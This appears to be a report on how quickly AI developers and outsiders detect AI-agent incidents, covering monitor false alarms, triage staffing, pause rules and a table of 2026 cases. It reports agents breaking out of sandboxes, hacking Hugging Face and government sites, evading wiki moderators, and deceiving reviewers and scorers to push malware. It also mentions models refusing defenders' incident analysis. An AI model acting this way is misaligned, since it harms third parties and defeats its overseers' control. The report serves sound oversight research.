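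Large incidents are easier to detect if the company groups its alerts. Suppose a monitor had a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face. On average, it would still flag 7 of them, but fewer than one of 700 harmless sessions. Seven alerts from the same test should stand out, but they would be easy to miss in a list of 1,000 from the whole company. However, the agents mostly ran on one model and behaved similarly, so a monitor that missed the behaviour in one agent might have missed it in nearly all of them.

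### Who noticed failures in Microsoft's AI services

Evidence about monitors in everyday use is scarce. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. The 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite comes from this study, which also compares these services with Microsoft's other cloud services.

| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
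|---|---|---|
| Reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Found by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to fix, in relative units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or in trials, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. Users were often the first to notice when a model gave useless answers, because the service was technically working.

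The study does not show how long detection took. Microsoft withheld the actual times, and the relative units cover only how long staff took to fix an incident. The 38.3% also does not measure how many incidents the monitors would have missed. A monitor might have found some of the incidents in that figure a few minutes later if a customer had not complained first, and the figure excludes incidents that nobody noticed.

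The figure is also a poor guide to agents that exceed their permissions. About half of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely involved slow or unreliable service, and another 36% involved failures to set up a model or other resources. Customers notice such problems, but they would be much less likely to notice an agent using somebody else's password, so a company has to rely more on its monitors to detect that kind of incident.

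The 11% false-alarm figure and the monitor's percentage in the million-session example measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted false alarms as a share of the incidents that monitors reported. By that measure, 99% of the alerts in the example are false. A monitor for service failures can have a much lower share of false alarms without being especially accurate, because such failures are common and fairly easy to recognise.

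### Detection within seconds in the AIR study

The fastest published times come from Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*. Their system checks an agent after each step that uses certain tools. It applies rules written in plain English, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". If the check finds an incident, the agent stops its task and tries to repair the damage.

The tests of AIR used agents that write code, operate a simulated household or use a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Many of the risky tasks produced no incident because the agent refused or failed, so the results below cover only the tasks that produced one.

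| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Average time to check | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

An AI check can run quickly enough to catch a mistake almost as soon as it happens. That is too late to save a deleted file, but early enough to remove a file that an agent has just copied to the wrong place. However, harmless household and browser tasks took about 40% longer with AIR's checks running.

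Xiao and colleagues say their times are not comparable with dwell time. Their clock starts when a rule begins checking a step, so it measures how long the check takes and excludes any time before someone thinks to write the relevant rule. The researchers wrote the rules themselves using the datasets' descriptions of the risks, so AIR's rules already targeted roughly the right behavior. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, with some of the risky tasks as examples, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent.

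AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%, or 35,000 false alerts in a million sessions. None of the 85 tasks involved the code agent, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 for unrelated reasons. The agent also applies AIR's rules to its own work, which is a weakness if the agent might deliberately break the rules and try to continue.

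### OpenAI's claim about its new monitors

Since July, OpenAI has extended its reasoning monitors to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools. The monitors check for signs of cheating, deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

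OpenAI says these monitors would have caught the early activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert would have come within about 52 hours of the agents' return to the internet, early enough to prevent the break-in if staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote plainly about what they were doing and OpenAI had the text. In a preliminary test on some of the July records, the review model from Codex also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But OpenAI has not said which activity would have triggered the page or how many other pages the monitors would have sent that week. If dozens had been false alarms, staff might have taken longer to act on the real one, or dismissed it. Staff received a genuine alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

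### Hindsight and unseen incidents

OpenAI made this claim after it knew what had happened in July. People who know how an incident unfolded can adjust a monitor until it catches that incident, but that success is then weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one.

Suppose a team tries 20 different rules, each with an independent 10% chance of flagging any particular incident. There is an 88% chance that at least one of them flags the incident the team is studying. The team can keep that rule and truthfully report that it would have caught the incident, but the rule still has a 10% chance of catching a different one.

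OpenAI's monitors are probably much better than this, because they look for broad kinds of misconduct and not only the tricks the agents used in July. OpenAI has not said whether it adjusted the monitors using the July records. It does say that hindsight helped it find similar behaviour in its old training and test records.

Part of the AIR study raises the same problem. After each incident, AIR wrote a new rule to block similar plans in future. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, the number of incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. This is good evidence that AIR can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but not that it would catch a new kind of mistake. The researchers write that a really different risk usually needs another rule.

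A more convincing trial would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen. The designers would first finish the monitor and agree not to change it. Another team would then stage several kinds of incident and hide them among ordinary sessions. That team would count how many incidents the monitor caught, how long it took to catch them and how many harmless sessions it flagged. OpenAI plans to test its controls regularly with automated probes, which could provide some of this evidence if different people design the probes and the monitors.

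Such a trial would need a fair number of incidents. If a monitor caught 9 out of 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it caught 90 out of 100, the range would be about 82% to 95%. The company would also need to repeat the trial as its models changed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some recent models more often suspect they are being tested and can sometimes evade monitors.

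## From an alert to a recognised incident

OpenAI's customer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review. A flag does not prove that the agent went against its instructions, because monitors also flag legitimate activity. Even when an alert is correct, staff may leave it unread, disbelieve it or misunderstand it.

### Triage step by step

Suppose a monitor flags an agent in an AI developer's test for logging in to a server with a password that nobody gave it. The alert either waits in a queue until someone on shift reaches it or goes out as a page to whoever is on call. The developer has to decide beforehand which alerts justify a page, so a fixed rule sets the first severity before anyone has looked at the details.

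The analyst who opens the alert checks whether it is a false alarm. The task's files may contain the password, or the researcher who designed the test may have wanted the agent to find it. If neither is true, the analyst needs to know whose server the agent logged in to, what it did there and whether other agents in the test are doing the same. One odd login might be minor, but the same password in forty agents' sessions suggests that the agents are sharing it.

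The analyst can then correct the severity level, which should depend on how bad the outcome could be and whether the activity is still going on, not on how certain the analyst is. A 20% chance that an agent is copying a model's weights is more urgent than a confirmed case of an agent reading a harmless web page it had no permission to open.

Somebody then has to decide whether to stop the test. If only the head of the research project may do that, waiting for them at three in the morning adds to the delay. An analyst with the authority to stop the test may also choose to let it run, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

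The alert may also need to reach people with different expertise. A security analyst knows what a stolen password means, but may not see why it matters that agents are leaving each other notes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security team wiped the agents' message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the software store in early July. The team had recognised a security breach, but the company did not yet understand what the message board meant for keeping its agents contained.

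### Twenty-one people to read 1,009 alerts

The monitor in the earlier example sends staff 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. To cover every day of the year with people who work five days a week, the company needs about 30, before allowing for holidays and illness.

With fewer people, unread alerts pile up. The table assumes that alerts arrive steadily, shifts cover the whole day evenly and staff read alerts in order.

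| People on duty each day | Alerts read a day | Unread after 30 days | Wait for an alert that arrives on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1,008 | 30 | 43 minutes |
| 20 | 960 | 1,470 | 1.5 days |
| 15 | 720 | 8,670 | 12 days |
| 10 | 480 | 15,870 | 33 days |

If a team of 21 loses one person, the wait rises from under an hour to a day and a half within a month. Even at full strength, the team has no spare capacity, so if a new test sets off 500 extra alerts, it never catches up. A team of 25 would clear them in under three days.

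Real teams rarely let a queue grow to 33 days. They read the alerts that look most serious and leave the rest. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) cites studies finding that analysts can examine only a small part of the thousands of alerts that arrive each day. Leaving some alerts unread keeps the wait short for the others. But if 15 people read 720 of the 1,009 daily alerts, chosen at random, they will miss two or three of the nine real ones each day on average. Choosing by severity works better if the ranking is good, though an alert for a real incident may never be read if it is ranked near the bottom.

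### Ireland's health service in 2021

On 18 March 2021 an employee of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. Just over eight weeks later, at about 01:00 on 14 May, the attackers launched the Conti ransomware across the HSE and six hospitals. It encrypted at least 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. Many staff went back to pen and paper, and the recovery took more than four months.

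The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which lists the warnings that came before the encryption.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two hacking tools, Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, on the first infected computer | The software is set to record and not to block, and nobody investigates |
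| 7 May | The software detects Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | HSE staff do not notice until their security supplier writes to them on 12 May |
| 10 May | A hospital asks its own supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts | The supplier calls the risk low, and the hospital does not investigate |
| 12 May | The HSE's supplier reports alerts on two servers and asks for a full scan | HSE staff run the scans the same day |
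| 12 May, late evening | Another hospital reports suspicious activity that seems to come from the HSE | The HSE decides the next day that the hospital is the source |
| 13 May | The supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | Security staff ask colleagues to restart the servers |

The first alert came 13 days after the infection and 44 days before the encryption, so more than three quarters of the attackers' time in the network came after the HSE's own software had detected them. Better sensors could have removed at most the first 13 days. The alert on 31 March was probably the best chance to stop the attack. Investigators found no significant activity by the attackers between 1 April and 6 May, so cleaning one computer might have been enough during those five weeks.

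Part of the explanation is that very few people were monitoring the systems. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices and about 15 full-time cybersecurity posts, two of them filled by students. Most of the cybersecurity staff had a general IT background, and nobody monitored the antivirus software around the clock. The attack also encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, so investigators could not establish which alerts had reached it.

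The warnings of 12 and 13 May did reach people, in a handful of emails. More readers would have helped only if one of them had known what the emails meant. Cobalt Strike is a tool for controlling other people's computers, made for security tests and popular with ransomware gangs. Finding it on several servers at once should have set off an emergency response, but the HSE's staff treated it as a maintenance problem to be fixed with a scan and a restart.

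PwC blames a lack of expertise and the absence of a process to follow. The HSE had no single person responsible for cybersecurity at senior or middle level, and no written plan for responding to a cyberattack. It had a contract with an outside firm for critical incidents but did not call the firm. No one connected the hospital's warning with the antivirus alerts. About twelve hours before the encryption began, an internal email described Hospital A as the threat and the HSE as its target.

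The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies the hospital that raised the alarm, which PwC calls Hospital A, as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. Beaumont had called in incident responders on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The attackers had been inside its network, but the ransomware never ran there. Ireland's Department of Health received a warning from its own supplier on 13 May, brought in outside help and installed modern security software, which blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. The hospital that accepted its supplier's reassurance was hit by the ransomware. The supplier had assumed that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but it had failed to isolate the malicious files.

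PwC thinks the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded as these two organisations did. PwC made that judgement in hindsight, and the HSE's network was far larger and harder to protect than theirs. But the Department of Health had less than a day to respond, so the time the HSE had left on 13 May could have been enough.

The HSE recognised the incident quickly once the ransomware ran. Hospitals began reporting failures at 02:50, and the HSE declared a critical incident at 04:41, less than four hours after the encryption started.

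### Paging, owners and triggers

Keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. The HSE's security operations team had five people, enough to cover one screen but do little else. Paging takes fewer working hours because the person on call can sleep until the phone rings, but it works only if calls are rare.

An organisation can also pay an outside firm to monitor its systems, as the HSE did after the attack. The firm's staff may know more about attacks than the client's staff do, but the client still needs someone who can judge a warning and has the authority to act on it. The HSE's supplier had already spotted the problem in May 2021, but its emails went to people who did not understand them.

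Naming that person takes little effort. PwC recommended that the HSE appoint a head of information security with access to its top managers. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must take part when a model misbehaves, and who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Who can approve a restart also matters, since OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding an intruder in its software store. But a named owner can become a bottleneck if no deputy covers nights and holidays.

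OpenAI is also writing severity triggers, which define the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and the response each level requires. They cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to defeat another company's security. The company says it is doing this because agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither the usual security categories nor the safety ones. With a trigger for unauthorised coordination, staff who found a message board would have to report it even if they saw no harm in it.

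Such triggers will give specialists more cases to review. OpenAI deliberately trains some models to work together, so the trigger needs a record of which agents have permission to communicate. A trigger also covers only listed behaviour, and the next odd behaviour may not be on the list. The company could reduce this problem by telling staff to escalate anything they cannot explain, but that would add still more cases.

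### OpenAI's two 30-minute rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds a second time limit to the company's target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

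The second rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Without it, work continues until someone makes the case for stopping, and an analyst who finds the evidence confusing will tend to wait. Under this rule, the HSE's staff would have had to isolate their servers on 12 May unless they could explain why Cobalt Strike was there.

If staff meet both limits, the pause comes at most an hour after the monitoring system finds the problem. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, and agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets at 14:43. A pause by 13:03 would have prevented that theft with an hour and forty minutes to spare. But an hour would be too slow to stop an agent that can copy a model's weights in that time, and the limits do not cover the time before the monitoring system finds the problem.

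An alert can come long after the action that prompted it. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an older monitor for OpenAI's coding agents, which assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of each interaction. If an agent worked for ten hours and did something dangerous in the first hour, staff might hear of it nine and a half hours later. The newer system's detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators.

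Both rules depend on people, since the first is a target and the second is an expectation that staff will act. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and on a tool to halt all tests of a given kind at once.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. In August the company required it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For the more capable Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model could use tools.

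### AI-assisted triage

A second AI monitor that rereads the first one's flags could cut the day's alerts to about 59, as in the earlier example. One person could read these in just under ten hours, little more than a single shift. The company would still need at least four or five people to have someone available at all hours, so below a certain number of alerts, the need for night cover determines the size of the team.

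AI can also gather the evidence an analyst needs to understand an alert. Cadet and colleagues built a system that searches an organisation's logs for signs of attack, summarises what it finds and gives a language model the parts relevant to a question, such as which computer the attackers infected. They tested it on 17 malware incidents. Claude Sonnet 4 found an average of 94% of the correct answers, and DeepSeek V3 found 89% at a fifteenth of the cost. The cloud models took one to two minutes per incident.

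These are older models, and current ones would probably do better. But the study doesn't show how well AI separates real alerts from false ones, because every incident in it contained an attack. Cadet and colleagues also developed their log searches for the kinds of attack they tested, and a new kind would need new searches. Without the searches, the logs were too long for the models to read, and the models missed all of the attackers' servers.

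Commercial models may refuse this kind of work, as they did when Hugging Face gave them the records of the July attack. The company advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running their own model also keeps the attackers' data, and any passwords in it, inside the defenders' organisation.

Running a model locally may reduce quality. In Cadet and colleagues' tests, the best local model, Llama 3.1, found 81% of the answers, 13 percentage points fewer than the best cloud model. A small organisation may also lack the hardware to run a large model. Providers could approve trusted defenders in advance so that their requests get through, but they would have to prevent attackers from obtaining the same approval.

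An agent's output can also mislead an AI system that reads it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes printed text designed to mislead automatic scorers. An agent could try the same on an AI that sorts alerts, which is a reason for people to review a sample of the alerts the AI dismisses.

### Drills that measure recognition

A company can measure its time to recognition by staging an incident and not telling the staff on duty. A small team might have a test agent use a planted password to log in to a server that holds nothing of value. The team records when the agent acts, when an alert goes out, when somebody opens it and when somebody correctly describes what is happening. The gaps between these times show where the delay is.

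To measure the last of the four times, responders in a useful drill say what they think the incident is, and the clock runs until they are right. A drill that stopped the clock at the first response would have given the HSE's staff a good result, because they answered their supplier's email of 12 May within the day. But they had run a scan without realising that attackers were in the network.

The results must also include the incidents that staff never recognise. Suppose a company stages 15 incidents and staff recognise nine, after 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 hours. The median of those nine is 2 hours. If the company treats the recognition times for the six missed incidents as longer than 20 hours, the median of all 15 is 12 hours. The company can make this correction because it knows how many incidents it staged, whereas published dwell times cannot include intrusions that nobody found.

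Responders may shut down something important during a drill, so an organiser has to be ready to step in. Staff who expect drills may also dismiss a real attack as a drill, much as hacking by an agent can look normal during a hacking test. The usual remedy is to require staff to respond in full until the organiser confirms that the incident is a drill.

AI developers do not seem to have published any recognition times from such exercises. OpenAI's planned automated probes will usefully check whether its controls detect an intrusion, but they don't test how quickly people respond to an alert. A probe that sets off an alert within a second would count as a success even if nobody read the alert for two days. The HSE had no recognition times from exercises either, because it had never rehearsed its technical response to a cyberattack.

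### Pausing on doubtful alerts

Pausing work whenever staff cannot rule out a problem will interrupt a lot of harmless research. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the alerts are real. Suppose a pause delays work by four hours, and a missed incident stops it for two weeks (336 hours), as long as OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for release after the July attack. If a pause always prevents the incident, pausing saves time on average when more than about 1.2% of alerts are real (4 hours divided by 336).

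Only 0.9% of the 1,009 daily alerts are real, so pausing for each one would waste more time than it saved. Pausing for the few that suggest a breach of a critical boundary would be well worth it if even one in twenty were real. This calculation is rough, because OpenAI's two-week stop was also a response to Astra's hacking ability, and the company used the time to strengthen its defences. But the two weeks leave out the harm to Hugging Face, and counting it would justify pausing on still weaker evidence.

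The other part of the objection is that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore alarms. If 19 of the last 20 pages were false, a responder at four in the morning will expect the next one to be false and may accept a weak explanation as conclusive. A forced pause adds to the temptation to dismiss the alert, because colleagues will complain about the lost time. OpenAI has not published how many of its pages are false, so outsiders cannot tell how serious this problem is there. The company could limit the problem by reserving pages for very few kinds of alert and having a second person check some dismissals.

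Avoiding pauses in work does not keep people alert either. As far as PwC's review shows, nobody at the HSE had been forced to stop work over a false alarm, but staff still treated the warnings as routine. Disconnecting 16 suspect systems on 13 May might have proved unnecessary, but it would have caused less disruption than switching off all systems, which the HSE did the next morning.

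## Discovery by victims, outsiders and later log reviews

Criminals revealed their attack on Ireland's health service by encrypting its files, but most of the AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 gave no such sign. People often discovered these incidents months later by searching old logs or the public web.

The table lists 14 AI incidents apart from the July attack on Hugging Face. "First noticed" is the earliest known date when somebody saw the activity, even if they misunderstood it. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

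| Incident | Began | First noticed | By whom | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run with Claude | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, which makes Claude | November 2025 |
| AWS outage caused by a coding agent | December 2025 | Presumably at once | Unknown | By June |
| Agents using the scanning service urlquery.net | 6 March or earlier | Unknown | Transluce, an outside research lab | 23 September |
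| Claude in Irregular's tests | April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in old logs | 30 July |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | May | By July | Unknown | 18 September |
| Attack on RubyGems | 5 May | Unknown | Outside researchers | Mid-September |
| Agents on Wikimedia's sites | 12 May | Unknown | Wikimedia, in a later search | Early October |
| German wiki | 24 May | 2 June, as spam | A moderator | 4 September |
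| US Education Department website | 17 June | By 25 September | Transluce | 30 September |
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | 28 July or shortly before | AISI's security monitoring, and outsiders | 4 August |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | Unknown | By 29 July | Irregular | By 5 August |
| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| ChatGPT users' images posted online | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, in a later review | 25 September |
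| Agents on Epoch AI's website | October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Old logs searched after a warning

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own logs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the second day it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the logs for 85 to 114 days by the time Anthropic identified it.

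The tests were capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

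PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. This stopped further downloads but did not lead anyone to the AI model that had made the package. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitors flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. The real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At Anthropic, they occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

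Anthropic still needed only a day to search for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. The search was probably quick because any outside connection was a fault in these tests, whereas stealing a password may be part of the exercise, depending on the scenario. Since the search was so short, most of the three-month delay came before anyone thought to look. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

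Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. Noqta reports that Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about a model that had broken into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. On 5 August, Willison (2026) linked to OpenAI's account of that case. Meta confirmed the same day that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw at another company. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said the break-ins had not warranted disclosure because the model caused no harm and stopped each time it identified the company as real.

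These four developers' cases are not independent. Irregular says the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario, but Anthropic writes that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. Either way, one supplier's mistake with internet access caused the same problem at several companies, so the four rows are weaker evidence of carelessness across the industry than they seem.

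OpenAI's own review goes beyond Irregular's tests. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites a person briefed on the matter as saying that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. In 53 instances, agents had taken images that people had given to ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. The images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. By 25 September, OpenAI had got most of the images taken down and was still trying to remove the rest. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents had also read US Census data and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI expects the review to take months.

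The review started late partly because OpenAI misread the July incident. Mills writes that the company first saw it mainly as a cybersecurity breach and later concluded that it belonged to a broader pattern of models using unacceptable means to finish difficult tasks. A company that thinks it has had a breach will look for other breaches and may not look for agents posting pictures.

### What outsiders found on the public web

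According to a timeline by Willison, agents began posting lists of links on the German wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator saw them nine days later, on 2 June, and removed them as spam. Two weeks later, activity rose sharply, with about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, the agents detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

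The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew about them 74 days before the public did. Outside researchers then found the wiki independently by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, which also reports that OpenAI already knew about it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

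Once the wiki became public on 4 September, other people knew what to search for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. Fortune (2026) reported that they had found 12 more within days, with activity from both before and after the period covered by the first report. Later in September, three of the four people who had written up the wiki published evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, from early May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison dates the first of those edits to 12 May.

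The longest trail came from urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web page for a user to check whether it is dangerous. An agent that could not open a page itself could ask urlquery to fetch it. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They are fairly confident about the activity from 6 March onwards and less so about signs from November 2025. They published on 23 September, 201 days after 6 March.

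In those scans, agents tried to hack data providers at the University of New Mexico on 25 and 26 May, the Data USA site on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Australia has also disclosed that an OpenAI agent reached non-public government information, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026).

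A week later the same group published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, which adds data from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026). The agents also tried a basic SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web request. Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. A spokesperson said a review had found no evidence that services were affected. Transluce does not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI.

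Outsiders can see what an agent sent but not why. In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, the agents sent a series of odd values for a US state's ID number, and Transluce could not tell what the values were for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of incident reporting, which relies mostly on public information and so leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. The developer that ran the agents could probably have found out from its logs in a few minutes.

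### Incidents noticed while they were under way

AISI found its own incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test with open internet access. In 10 of them, agents took forbidden action against real people or organisations. Most of this action came from one agent running on Claude Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and invented people to vouch for the code. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Cyber Daily dates the public report to 4 August.

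The alert depended on the agent's use of Tor, which it chose to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI had no monitor on the test itself, so an agent that contacted the same people over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

Members of the public had also spotted the malicious code. One of the project's maintainers refused to accept it, and somebody warned publicly that it contained malware. According to Willison's summary of AISI's technical paper, the agent denied this and then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The agent's reply shows that the warning came before AISI stopped it, but the person who gave the warning could not have known that a British government body was running the agent.

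In the espionage campaign, the model's developer was well placed to notice the attacks because it could see the same customer giving instructions about many targets, while each victim could see only the activity on its own network. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports that Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, while monitoring real attacks that used AI agents. It says the attackers, who are believed to be connected to China, had used extended role-playing to trick Claude into helping.

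*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes the most recent case in the table. In three events in October, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data. The agents were taking part in an evaluation by another company, Trajectory Labs. The events happened at least eight weeks after AISI published its report, so the publicity had not stopped test agents from reaching third parties' websites.

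The outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was much easier to notice. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) write in *Signals in the Noise* that in December 2025 a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours, and customers presumably noticed at once. Detecting the deletion within a minute would have helped little, because the agent had already done the damage. For such incidents, requiring approval before an agent deletes anything would help more than faster discovery.

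### Few cases, selected by disclosure

Only three incidents in the table were discovered through a sign other than an outage and have reasonably precise dates for both their start and their discovery. The delay was about three days at AISI, nine days for the wiki's moderator and roughly three months for Anthropic's earliest case. A median of three such different numbers would mean very little. Still, the table shows that an incident can go unnoticed for months in the records of a company with complete logs and a large security budget.

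This list of incidents can't be used to estimate how often this happens or which developers are the most careless. OpenAI and Anthropic have several entries partly because they searched their logs and published what they found. A developer that never searched its logs would have no entries. Google's case is included because a newspaper asked. In October Anthropic disclosed more activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. The State Department's part in the incident might still be unknown if two unnamed people had not told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through one of the department's forms.

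The table may also overstate how many incidents outsiders discovered. RubyGems or the Education Department could have noticed strange traffic at the time, blocked it and told nobody, and the discovery would then be listed under whoever published later. This is one reason not to compare the table with Mandiant's finding that victims detected 52% of network intrusions themselves.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and thinks that similar behaviour at several companies may be a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. The table gives this some support, since AISI's test and OpenAI's training did not involve Irregular. But the Irregular cases mainly show that a model told to hack a company will hack a real one if it believes the company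 is fictional.

Researchers need the companies' own dates to measure detection delay, because public incident databases usually record a hidden incident only after somebody else has found it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD's monitor finds incidents through the news media, while the AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public. The AI Incident Database's *Internal Anthropic research test models* page dates one of the Claude break-ins to 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account. The break-in must have happened by 24 July, when Anthropic found it in old logs. Using the database's date as the start would therefore give a negative detection delay.

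Database editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry dated 6 September, covers both the wiki takeover and the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers quoted by Fortune believe different groups of agents were responsible, because those on the wiki had permission to use the web, while those that attacked Hugging Face had to break out of a sandbox. The databases are still useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of harm recur.

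### Twelve traces of a loss of control

Bollinger and colleagues published their study on 23 June, the day after the German wiki fell silent and before any of the 2026 cases in the table were public. They asked whether people outside AI companies could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They used open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from information anyone can lawfully obtain, such as public websites, company filings and internet registration records.

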